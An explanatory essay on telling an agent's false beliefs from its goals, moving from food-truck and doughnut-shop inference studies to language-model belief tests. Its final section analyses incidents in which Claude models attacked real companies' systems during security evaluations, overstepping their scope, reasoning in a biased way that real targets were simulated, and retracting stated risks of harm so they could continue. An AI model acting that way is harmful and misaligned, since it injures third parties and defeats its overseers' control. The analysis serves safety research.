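Neth also points out that an agent values free information only if it maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Some alternative decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and an agent that follows one of them may avoid evidence because it could be misleading. Correct updating is computationally intractable in general, so a sophisticated machine should allow that it might update badly, and it will then turn down free information in some situations. A referee suggested that designers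 could avoid building risk-averse machines. Neth accepts that this is reasonable, but replies that many people are risk-averse and may want their machines to be risk-averse too.

He grants for the sake of argument that it makes sense to describe AI systems as following decision rules. Nothing in the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility, let alone maximising someone else's utility while uncertain what it is. The off-switch game describes how a machine with that objective would behave, but not how to build one.

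## The walk to a closed restaurant: telling a false belief from an unusual goal

The robots in the last section learned what their users wanted by watching them. This is harder when the user has a false belief. Suppose an observer sees a man pass two cafés and walk to a noodle restaurant that closed last week. He may have thought it was open. He may have thought it was probably closed, but wanted noodles enough to take the chance. Or he may have wanted something else, such as a photograph of the shopfront. His walk depends on both his probabilities and his utilities, and the observer can see neither.

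### Food trucks and doughnut shops

In 2011, the cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum published a model that infers both at once. It assumes that a person plans sensibly given what he believes and wants, and it reverses that assumption with Bayes's rule:

P(beliefs, desires | actions) ∝ P(actions | beliefs, desires) · P(beliefs, desires)

The test case was a hungry student looking for a food truck. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican trucks compete for two parking spaces. The student can see a Korean truck in the near space, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. He would have stopped at the Korean truck at once if he liked Korean food best, and he wouldn't have turned back if he liked Lebanese food best. So he probably wanted Mexican food and thought the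 Mexican truck might be in the far space, although it appears nowhere in the scene.

People watched animations of such walks and rated what the student wanted and what he had believed. Their ratings followed the model's, more closely for desires than for beliefs. A simpler model that assumed the student knew where every truck was matched their ratings less well, because it couldn't explain why he would make a detour to check.

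*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) added temptation to the possible explanations. Its agents may multiply the value of a reward d days away by 1/(1 + d). Such an agent takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to it now. It prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but when the 30th day comes, it takes the $100 instead. A "sophisticated" agent foresees this change and plans around it, while a "naive" agent doesn't foresee it and so has a false belief about its own future choices.

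The agents walk around a small grid with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. One agent sets out for the café by the shortest route but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Another takes a longer route to the café that avoids this doughnut shop but passes the noodle shop. The model describes each agent by its utilities, its beliefs about which places are open, how steeply it discounts the future, whether it is naive or sophisticated, and how randomly it acts. It then calculates which combinations make the observed walk likely.

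If the noodle shop is closed, the longer route has at least two good explanations. The agent may have been avoiding doughnuts, or it may have wanted noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the café. In the second explanation, the model links whether the agent likes noodles to what it believed about the shop. The walk is evidence that the agent likes noodles if it was confident the shop was open, but no evidence either way if it thought the shop was closed.

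Evans and colleagues asked 71 people to explain one of these walks in their own words, without telling them what the agent knew. People most often gave the three kinds of explanation that the model rated highest. False beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation. The model ranks temptation lower because it requires finely balanced utilities. The agent must like the café more than doughnuts, but not so much more that it could safely walk past them. When another 120 people knew that the agent had its facts right, and had already seen evidence that it liked the café, they rated temptation highest.

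In a final experiment, 50 people saw an agent go to the doughnut shop twice and the café once, by the long route. The model gave a probability of 59% that the agent preferred the café, and 54% of the people agreed. The margin of error was 7 points, so the people may have been evenly split, but about half of them still did not infer that the agent preferred the place it chose most often. The experiments compare the model with human judgment, which could itself be wrong. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard among the next steps.

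### Two walkers with the same expected utility

Suppose the man who walked to the noodle restaurant had turned down a guaranteed meal worth 4 to him, and that going without a meal is worth 0. If he was 90% sure that the restaurant was open and its noodles are worth 5 to him, the expected utility of walking was 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. If he was only 45% sure but the noodles are worth 10, it was 0.45 × 10 = 4.5. In either case he would walk, but would take the guaranteed meal if it were worth more than 4.5. An observer therefore couldn't tell the two cases apart by offering him guaranteed meals of any value.

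To separate them, the observer has to change one factor without changing the other. The simplest way is to offer the same noodles for certain, perhaps by delivery, against something worth 7. The confident man takes the thing worth 7, because noodles are worth only 5 to him, while the man who was taking a long shot chooses the noodles. (To find something worth 7, the observer can look for a prize that each man likes just enough to swap the sure meal for a 4-in-7 chance of winning it.)

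The observer can also change what the men believe. Suppose a third man doesn't care for noodles but wants a photograph of the shopfront, which is worth 4.5 to him whether or not the restaurant is open.

| Test | 90% sure, noodles worth 5 | 45% sure, noodles worth 10 | Wants a photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noodles for certain, or something worth 7 | takes the other thing | takes the noodles | takes the other thing |
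| Learns that it opens on half of such days | takes the sure meal | walks | walks |
| Learns that it is closed | takes the sure meal | takes the sure meal | walks |
| £10 if it is open, or £10 if a coin lands heads | bets on the restaurant | bets on the coin | depends on his belief |

If the restaurant is equally likely to be open or closed, walking there has an expected value of 2.5 for the man who values noodles at 5 and 5 for the man who values them at 10, so only the second still walks. If they all learn that the restaurant is closed, the men who want noodles stop walking there, but the photographer still goes. Ward's test of belief works the same way, and it can't show what the photographer believed because he walks either way.

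The first and third rows together identify all three men, though no single row does. These rows work only if the men believe what the observer tells them and their utilities stay the same throughout.

### Preferences that leave the probabilities open

The statisticians and philosophers Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 how much depends on that last condition. If the value of an outcome may depend on the state of the world in which it arrives, an agent's preferences do not determine its probabilities. For any positive numbers c(z), we can divide the probability of each state z by c(z) and multiply every utility in that state by c(z). The products stay the same, so every act keeps its expected utility. (If the new probabilities don't add up to 1, rescaling them changes all the expected utilities by the same factor and leaves their order alone.)

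For example, for the man who is 90% sure and values noodles at 5, we can halve his probability that the restaurant is open and double all his utilities for that case. His probability that it is closed then rises from 10% to 55%, so we multiply his utilities for that case by 2/11.

| Option | Value if open (45%) | Value if closed (55%) | Expected utility | Expected utility for the original man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
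| Walk to the restaurant | 10 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| The sure meal | 8 | 8/11 | 4 | 4 |
| Noodles delivered for certain | 10 | 10/11 | 5 | 5 |
| The thing worth 7 | 14 | 14/11 | 7 | 7 |

This new man is only 45% sure that the restaurant is open, yet he makes the same choice as the original man from every set of options, including the one that separated the first two walkers. He would also bet on the restaurant over the coin. Ordinary evidence doesn't help an observer tell the two men apart, because it multiplies both men's odds by the same factor, so their choices still match. An announcement that fixed both men's probabilities at 50% would separate them, but the observer would have to assume that they believed it.

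The new man cares 11 times as much about everything when the restaurant is open as when it is closed. It is strange for someone's values to depend on whether a restaurant is open, but a person buying health insurance may well value money differently when ill than when healthy. Savage's method of deriving probabilities from choices avoids the problem by assuming that a prize is worth the same in every state.

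### Wants, or mistakes in pursuing them

Until now, each walker has chosen the best act by his own lights. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann considered what an observer can infer without assuming this. They split an agent into a reward function, which is what it wants, and a planner, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all the agent's errors. The observer sees only the behaviour, and many pairs produce exactly the same behaviour:

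- The man plans perfectly, and wants nothing except to do precisely what he does. This is the 1-or-0 utility function from the thermostat section.
- He wants nothing at all, and his planner makes him walk to the restaurant regardless.
- He wants to do the opposite of everything he does, and his planner always picks the worst available action.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest pair that fits the man's behaviour doesn't rule out these contrived accounts. A short program can compute his behaviour from any complete, sensible account of him, such as one that includes a taste for noodles, some false beliefs and a tendency to give in to doughnuts. The contrived accounts need only a description of that behaviour and a few extra lines, so they are never much longer than the sensible account. They may be a good deal shorter, because the sensible account also has to distinguish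 his wants from his mistakes.

This is consistent with the experiments on triangles in a maze, which fixed the agent's possible goals and its way of pursuing them in advance, so its behaviour was informative about its goal. Levine makes the same point about world-models. We can infer an agent's beliefs from its choices if we know its utility function, as with the two doctors, but we can't infer both its goal and its world-model without further assumptions.

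Wilder concludes in *Do LLMs have beliefs* that we can't avoid some normative standard for how beliefs, statements and actions ought to fit together, because sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can rationalise any behaviour. This doesn't make every attribution arbitrary, because we can state the standard openly and ask whether people or machines of the relevant kind are likely to meet it.

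### Assumptions that restore an answer

An observer can infer an agent's beliefs from its choices if they know what the payoffs are worth to it, or infer what it wants if they know its beliefs. If both are unknown, the observer can assume that the value of a prize doesn't depend on the state of the world, offer bets at many odds, and recover both from the pattern of choices. The observer also has to limit the kinds of irrationality the agent might have. Evans and colleagues allow random errors and one form of discounting, but not an agent that always picks the worst action.

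Another useful assumption is that tastes change more slowly than beliefs. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) apply it to simulated pedestrians who choose among 24 destinations in six categories, such as places to eat. Every destination is open, but each pedestrian believes that some are closed. A neural network compares a pedestrian's long-run habits with recent trips. If a pedestrian has stopped visiting a favourite place, the network treats this as evidence that they believe it is closed.

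The network learned to do this from simulations labelled with the pedestrians' actual beliefs and desires. Doering and colleagues don't claim that behaviour alone would have been enough. Outside the simulation, a person might also stop going to a noodle restaurant because they are tired of noodles, but the simulated pedestrians' tastes are fixed.

An agent's beliefs can also improve while the observer watches. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer trying to infer the rewards of a learner who is still working out how to get them. They assume either that the learner's average regret shrinks towards zero or that its behaviour approaches a nearly optimal pattern with random errors. Under these assumptions, they prove guarantees for some inference methods and, in other cases, that no guarantee is possible.

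### Predicting an agent whose goal is known

An observer who knows an agent's exact goal may still be unable to predict what it will do in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, to get the best result for the patient. The AI has learned exactly how each treatment works out in its present environment, where 40% of patients naturally have good blood pressure. The hospital then starts giving everyone a second drug that guarantees good blood pressure, and the observer tries to predict which treatment the AI will choose.

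Of the 40% of patients with naturally good blood pressure, all do well under treatment 1 and half do well under treatment 0. The other 60% have never had good blood pressure, so the data don't show how either treatment would work for them if they did. Across all patients, treatment 1 could therefore succeed in anything from 40% to 100% of cases, and treatment 0 in anything from 20% to 80%. Bellot and colleagues construct two world-models that both fit everything seen so far. In the first, treatment 1 would succeed 80% of the time and treatment 0 would succeed 20% of the time, so an AI with this model will choose treatment 1. In the second, the figures are 40% and 80%, so an AI with this model will choose treatment 0.

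At least one of these models is false, but no observation in the old environment could show which. Richens and Everitt's theorem about recovering a causal model avoids this problem because it assumes the observer can watch the agent under many interventions.

Sometimes the observer can still rule out a choice. Suppose 90% of patients already had good blood pressure, and 80% of all patients had good blood pressure and did well under treatment 1, compared with 30% under treatment 0. The remaining 10% can add at most 10 points to either figure, so treatment 1 would succeed at least 80% of the time and treatment 0 at most 40%. An AI that had learned the present environment correctly could not prefer treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues prove that, for interventions of this kind, an observer can exclude an action only when bounds like these don't overlap. They also show that an observer can't tell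 from behaviour alone whether an AI believes its decisions are fair or harmful.

### Values, roles and lies

In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2026) report that motivations are much easier to infer from behaviour than "belief systems". They had a language model, Llama 3.1-8B, play characters that each combined one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) with one of nine belief systems. They then trained classifiers to identify the character from its actions in a grid world. The belief systems were the moral alignments of the game Dungeons & Dragons, from Lawful Good to Chaotic Evil, rather than beliefs about facts, so the result does not answer the restaurant problem.

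The classifiers identified a character's motivation 98–100% of the time. The best classifier identified the alignment 34% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. A character who wants wealth keeps collecting valuable things, but one who helps a stranger may be kind or may expect a favour in return. Motivation and alignment are both parts of what an agent values, so the study provides little evidence about how to tell either from a false belief.

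Some of the difficulty may also come from the model playing the character. In one example, a Chaotic Evil character reports a prison warden's abuse to the authorities, and Starace and Soule suspect that safety training made Llama less likely to play villains. If the model doesn't act out an alignment, a classifier can't recover it from the behaviour. The classifiers also did worse on behaviour generated by other language models.

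Whether a false statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes and what it is trying to achieve. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers can't yet test a deception detector properly because they lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Strategic deception means trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something, so labeling a statement means making a claim about the model's beliefs and goals. For current language models, there may be no fact that settles whether such a claim is true.

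In one experiment, Smith and colleagues used a system prompt to tell Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. If Gemini then says that it is Qwen, it might be lying, playing a part, or sincerely mistaken. They found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim, but this difficulty disappeared when the prompt was "Pretend you are Qwen" instead. In other tests, they gave the model a role, such as a secret service agent guarding documents, and it nearly always returned to its usual identity when told it could stop role-playing. They infer that the plain statement probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, while the secret agent was a role.

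They recommend comparing closely related situations, as the observer did with the walkers. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to mislead its owner, or may have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining when the owner is clearly sceptical, the second explanation gains support. Researchers can rewrite a language model's prompt as often as they like, but a model that is keeping up a lie may also lie in answer to follow-up questions. Researchers then have to infer its belief from its behaviour in other contexts, and the change of context may have changed the belief.

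### Do language models act on the probabilities they state?

Unlike a dung beetle, a language model can state its probability for an event. If the model also acted on that probability, an observer could use it to tell a false belief from an unusual goal. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested whether models bet in the direction of their stated beliefs, and found inconsistencies. Betting against a stated belief is harder to justify than refusing to bet, because an agent that puts an event at 60% may decline an even-odds bet out of caution, but caution gives it no reason to bet against the event.

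In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed tests that don't require knowing the model's utility function. They asked four models for the probability that a patient had a condition, and separately asked each model to diagnose the patient or defer. If the stated probability is the belief behind the decision, it should reflect all the information the model used to predict the illness. Suppose a model gives 30% to each of 100 patients but diagnoses only half of them, and those it diagnoses turn out to be ill more often than the rest. Its decisions must then have drawn on information that the stated 30% left out.

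All 16 combinations of model and medical dataset failed this test, mostly by small margins. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced the average squared error in predicting the illness by about 15% for Llama 4 Scout, and by 5–6% for DeepSeek R1 and two settings of GPT-5.

A second test checks that, as the stated probability of illness rises, the model shifts towards actions that are better if the patient is ill. Only Llama 4 Scout clearly failed it, on one dataset. Yamin and colleagues prove that an agent passes both tests if and only if its behaviour matches that of some nearly rational agent that really holds the stated beliefs. The proof assumes that utility depends on the action and the illness, but not directly on the patient's other details. Without this assumption, any behaviour would pass, because a model could count as wanting to give each patient whatever diagnosis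 it gave. A model that was skilled enough at deception could also pass both tests.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether a single number per case could predict a model's answers to 16 different prompts. The cases involved screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision. Many decisions came in matched sets of three, which are equivalent for anyone who simply maximises the expected payoff:

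- act if the probability is above one third;
- act, given that a missed case costs twice as much as a false alarm;
- accept a bet that pays 2 if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't.

For the most capable models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, a single number inferred from all of a model's other answers predicted its answers well. When two cases led to different answers, the number ranked them in the right order 80–95% of the time. The model's own stated probability had over 90% of that number's predictive value. Weaker models were less predictable and often needed a higher probability to accept the bet than to act in the other two versions. Smolin and Wilder point out that this could be risk aversion rather than a mistake.

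Their method avoids the restaurant problem by telling the model the payoffs. This relies on the model adopting those payoffs, and the results suggest that strong models mostly do.

The belief may also belong to a single run rather than to the model as a whole. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and, after each piece of reasoning, asked repeatedly for a probability. Differences between the pieces of reasoning explained about half of the variation in the answers. An observer who infers a belief from one conversation may therefore predict another conversation less well.

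None of this requires the stated probabilities to be right. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine programming contracts that each paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. A model that cared only about expected profit should have accepted a contract whenever it put its chance of success above 50%. The researchers chose the contracts so that each model could complete about half of them, but every model overestimated its chances, even after seeing its own failures. The models did badly, yet Barkan and colleagues report that their decisions were consistent with maximising expected utility given those estimates. Like the man who drank petrol, the models chose sensibly given a false belief.

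To show this, Barkan and colleagues had to estimate each model's utility function from its decisions, which raises the problem of the two walkers again. With experience, Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut the share of contracts it accepted to about half, although its stated chance of success fell much less. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as strong risk aversion, but Sonnet might instead have been acting on a lower probability than it stated.

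A different offer could help separate these explanations. The model chooses between $1 if it completes the task and $1 if a coin lands heads, with nothing to lose either way. The prizes are the same, so risk aversion makes no difference, and a model that chooses the coin is acting as if its chance of success were below 50%. This inference assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the model whether or not it completes the task, and that it doesn't care about completing the task for its own sake.

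## Claude models that attacked real systems in an exercise they were told was simulated

In 2026, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, disclosed that several of them had broken into the systems of real organisations during security tests. The stakes were higher than in Barkan and colleagues' experiment, where a model that overestimated its programming ability could lose only a dollar per contract. The security-test prompts had falsely told the Claude models that they had no internet access. Anthropic initially explained the incidents in a way that made the models seem much like the man who trusted a bottle and drank petrol, but later concluded that the false information accounted for only part of what they did.

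### Four incidents, seven runs

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Anthropic uses them to measure a model's hacking ability before release, so it switches off the safeguards that it adds to released models. Irregular, an outside partner, built the exercises, and a misconfiguration gave the models internet access. The prompts didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work without human intervention.

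| Model | Runs | What the model took the real systems for | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | part of the exercise | it used up its budget of text |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | a real company taking part in the exercise | it lost access, in the run that Anthropic studied most closely |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | a simulated internet | time ran out |
| Internal research model | 1 | a replica of the internet | it recognised a real company and stopped |

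In all seven runs, the models gained unauthorised access to real systems and caused harm. Anthropic reported three of the incidents on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 runs. In August it found the fourth, from January, among runs that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

### The July explanation

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed the attacks to the models' false belief that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. It described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the test). Anthropic called the models' belief arguably reasonable. The prompt had told them there was no internet, and builders of such exercises often add realistic details,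 so realism is not clear evidence that a target is real. The models also kept looking for the flag throughout. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) likewise emphasised that they had stuck to their assigned task and not pursued goals of their own.

If this explanation is right, the models attacked because of what they believed, and accurate information should have prevented the attacks. But some of the facts Anthropic reported in July already fit it badly. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that it had reached a real system, and it continued each time. Mythos 5 wrote early on that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then decided that it was in a simulation. It did so partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was correct but which it took as proof that somebody had staged them.

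By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic was describing two failures in the models themselves: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It had not yet determined how far the models had realised that the internet was real, or whether they had knowingly ignored the signs. It also advised people who build such tests to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The second wording restrains a model only as long as the model believes it, so a model that finds a working connection no longer has that reason to stay offline, while an instruction not to access the internet would still apply.

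### What changed in September

On 9 September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) replaced the July explanation. The July report had relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, which regularly called the internet a simulation. Anthropic now wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" on the basis of what Claude said. It identified two problems:

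- biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively so as to justify what it is doing;
- recklessness, in which a model keeps trying to complete its task even when this could do harm.

Besides reading the model's reasoning, the investigators cut off the record of a run at a chosen point and asked the model questions about its situation. They also edited the record, for instance by adding signs that a target was real, and let the model continue from there to see whether its actions changed. These reruns vary the evidence to separate beliefs from goals, as the observer did with the man who walked to the closed restaurant. However, when a model continues from the middle of a run, the record already contains harmful steps, and the model may simply carry on in the same way.

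The Claude models had the relevant observations but misread them because their reasoning was biased. The false beliefs in earlier sections had different sources. The vacuum robot started with an outdated probability, and the AIXI agent never took the action that would have corrected its dogmatic prior.

Suppose an agent starts with odds of 99 to 1 that its surroundings are simulated, then makes ten independent observations, each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Bayes's rule multiplies the odds of "real" by 2^10, or 1,024, so the agent should end up about 91% sure that it is on the real internet. If it counts one observation correctly but dismisses the other nine as neutral, it remains about 98% sure that it is in a simulation.

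An agent should find a perfect copy of the internet improbable from the start, since somebody would have had to build it. According to the prompt, the exercise had no internet access, which gave the agent little reason to expect a copy of the whole internet. A perfect copy would produce exactly the same observations as the real internet, so the observations wouldn't favour either hypothesis and the agent could keep its original odds. But those odds should already be against the copy, so this argument does little to defend the biased reader.

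### How sure is sure enough

Whether a model's stated belief would justify its actions depends on how bad it considers the harm. Suppose completing the task is worth 1, whether or not the target is real, and harming a real target is worth −20. If the model assigns probability p to the target being real, attacking has an expected value of 1 − 20p and stopping has a value of 0. Attacking is therefore rational only if p is below 5%.

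An agent that attacks despite putting the chance that the target is real at 50% either counts the harm as less than twice the value of the flag or is not acting on the belief it states. If the agent has only a 10% chance of finding the flag, the threshold above which it should not attack falls from 5% to 0.5%.

The agent could also check first, as the drinker could sniff the bottle. If it thinks there is a 4% chance that the target is real, attacking at once has an expected utility of 0.20, but a perfectly reliable check with no drawbacks would raise this to 0.96. So even an agent that is fairly confident it is in a simulation has a strong reason to check. The models had no perfect test, and nobody knows what numbers, if any, would describe their values.

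### Opus 4.7: a real company, assumed to be in scope

Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company when it found a real one with a nearly identical name. It correctly described the company's users as real but wrongly believed it had permission to attack the company. It reasoned that the company was part of the exercise because the names matched and it could reach the company from the exercise network.

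When the investigators asked whether the company was real, the model answered yes 89% of the time and gave an unsure answer the rest of the time. When they asked whether it was authorised to access the company's system, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had given the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, it answered every time that its actions were not permitted.

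They also reran the attack with different additions to the record:

| Addition | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 accessed the real system | Reruns in which it did more than read |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing that the company was an established business | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A note in the user's turn prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

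More evidence that the company was real made little difference, as one would expect if the model already believed it. Signs that it lacked permission made a large difference. By Ward's test of belief, Opus 4.7 falsely believed that it was authorised, because it acted as it would with permission and acted differently when it learned that it had none. (The user's note is weaker evidence for this than the notice on the company's system, since a model might obey an order without changing its mind about anything.)

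This doesn't settle whether Opus 4.7 acted rationally on its beliefs. When asked what the system was, it gave average probabilities of 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to something built for the exercise, and 25% to a real company with no connection to the exercise. With a 25% risk of attacking an unconnected company, the attack makes sense only if the harm counts for less than 4. Yet in one reply the model put the probability that it was authorised at 95%, and the remaining 5% risk is exactly the break-even point when the harm counts for 20. It is also unclear whether either figure influenced the attack. When Anthropic replayed key moments, ownership or permission came up in the model's reasoning in only 1.5% of reruns, so it may have produced the probabilities only because it was asked.

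Opus 4.7 acted wrongly by the evidence-relative standard. A matching name and an open connection are poor evidence that a company has agreed to an attack, and the model almost never looked for better evidence. It also acted wrongly by the fact-relative standard, because the company had not agreed to the attack.

The early version of Opus 4.6 made a similar assumption. It accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised this and tried to end the task. The command failed because of another misconfiguration, and seven later attempts to give up also failed. It then attacked a third party's system. The model never called its surroundings simulated in its reasoning, but it treated the system it was attacking as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages, and raised the possibility that the system was unrelated in only 1%. Anthropic considers this incident less worrying than the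 others, but has assessed it only briefly. Trying to quit was the right choice, and when that failed, the model could still have done nothing for the rest of the run.

### The research model: a careful test with the wrong result

The internal research model, which Anthropic considers roughly as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target midway through the run, when the exercise's timer shut down the target machine. While searching for the machine, the model reached the internet, then spent about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) testing whether this internet was real.

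The security certificates matched the genuine ones, but some replies came back implausibly fast, and a well-known public resource was missing. The model concluded that it was in a sealed replica. In its reasoning, it treated 31% of the observations as signs of a real system, 38% as signs of a simulation and 24% as ambiguous. Separate copies of the model, which judged each observation in isolation, took 66% as signs of the real internet. When the investigators replayed the deliberation, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

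Much later, after breaking into a real system, the model recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, for up to ten actions each time, it backed off in only 5.5% of reruns, although the original stop had been the most encouraging part of Anthropic's account in July.

We can't tell from this figure how long the model would have continued. If each stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, its chance of stopping would have been 43% within 100 actions and 94% within 500. If whatever made it continue in one stretch also made it continue in the next, it could have gone on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

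Further reruns tested whether the model's actions followed its conclusion about reality. The investigators wrote a sentence into the beginning of its reasoning and let it continue:

| Change | Reruns in which the model backed off |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| A fictitious company's name in place of the real one | 0% |
| A sentence asserting that the internet was simulated | 0% |
| A neutral sentence | 14% |
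| A sentence asserting that the situation was real | 100% |

The false-belief explanation therefore fits the research model better than it fits Mythos 5. The research model always stopped once its reasoning contained the conclusion that the target was real, but it rarely drew this conclusion from the evidence.

Its determination to finish the task seems to have been part of the reason. When Anthropic gave it a command for ending a broken task without penalty, it used the command in every rerun within four turns of losing its target. Without the command, and when all the evidence clearly showed that the targets in front of it were real, it never tried to attack them, but it always looked for other targets that might be simulated. An agent that searches like this is likely to make a mistake eventually, even if each of its judgments is fairly good. If it mistook one real target in ten for a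 simulated one, it would have an 88% chance of making that mistake at least once among 20 real targets.

The attack meets the belief-relative standard because it was rational given what the model believed. It doesn't meet the evidence-relative standard, because copies of the model judged that most of the evidence was against that belief. The model had still looked before acting, as Russell and Norvig ask of a pedestrian. The attack was wrong given the facts, and stopping was right by all three standards.

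### Mythos 5: "simulation", whatever the evidence

After reaching the internet, Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its environment was real, although it went on to attempt several things that Anthropic considers unlikely to be part of any exercise. It usually treated signs that the environment was real as signs of an elaborate simulation. In five places it noted that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated, though none of these steps was itself harmful.

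Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received during the run, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of them came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly identified only 1% as signs of the real internet, described 72% as part of the simulation, and did not address the question for the other 27%. *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, a commentary by the technology company noze, treats this gap as central to the case against the July explanation. However, the comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The copies had not seen the prompt's statement that there was no internet, which is a legitimate reason to read the same output differently, and they were asked directly whether the outputs came from real systems.

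A second finding does not have this problem. The investigators stopped the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers. This fell to about 15% some 180 actions later, and eventually to nearly zero, although the model kept seeing evidence that the internet was real. A Bayesian's probability that the actions might affect real systems should, on average, have risen. The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question came with a promise that no operator would read the answer (27%, against 13% otherwise).

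The reruns then tested whether stronger evidence that the target was real would change what Mythos 5 did. When signs of a real system were added as it was about to commit to its plan, it said the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11% without them. It went ahead in about 45% of reruns either way. In reruns from an earlier point, it took actions outside the exercise roughly 74–89% of the time, and the signs again had no clear effect.

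The model changed course only when a line of output explicitly identified the machine it had reached as a live host on the public internet, not a replica. After that, it never continued with its original approach, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

The 88% is a share of reruns, not a probability that the model assigned. A model that writes "this might be real" may still assign that only a 2% chance, and with a harm of 20 it could rationally continue. If its probability had risen to 50%, it may have continued because it gave little weight to harm. Stopping when the target is certainly real implies a harm above 1, and attacking at 50% implies a harm below 2, so a harm of 1.5 would account for both.

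Alternatively, the stated belief may have had little to do with the action. The investigators inserted a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder came immediately before the model's next move, the model stopped 90% of the time. With one turn of its own activity in between, it stopped 55% of the time, and with three turns, 40%. The target and the reminder were the same in each case, so a fixed probability and a fixed disutility of harm can't easily explain the difference. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in Opus 4.7 and the research model.

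The model's answers to follow-up questions suggest that it sometimes changed its belief to fit its plan. In one exchange, it put the probability that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead, it called that estimate a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less. Overall, when the model had admitted some chance of harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7%.

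An agent that assigns a 10% probability to a harm of 20 should stop, but it can also satisfy the expected-utility rule by lowering that probability to 2% and continuing. The rule applies to whatever probabilities the agent currently holds, so it can't be used to distinguish a belief that led to an action from one the agent adopted to permit it. Detecting the difference requires a standard for how the agent should have formed the belief.

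Anthropic also examined Mythos 5 with a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model referred to a simulation, these descriptions indicated that its surroundings were real. The tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence that the model had doubts it didn't express. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest in its reasoning.

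Mythos 5 was therefore wrong to attack by the evidence-relative and fact-relative standards. By the belief-relative standard, attacking was rational if Mythos 5 was as sure that the exercise was simulated as it usually claimed, though it sometimes claimed to see a 10% risk. If it had doubts that it didn't express, attacking was irrational unless it cared little about harm.

### Newer models and a simulated replica

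To test whether newer models would behave the same way, Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, Mythos 5.1 in 33%, Opus 5 in 31% and Sonnet 5 in 12%. The rates did not improve steadily from one generation to the next. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had lower rates than Opus 5, at 21% and 22%.

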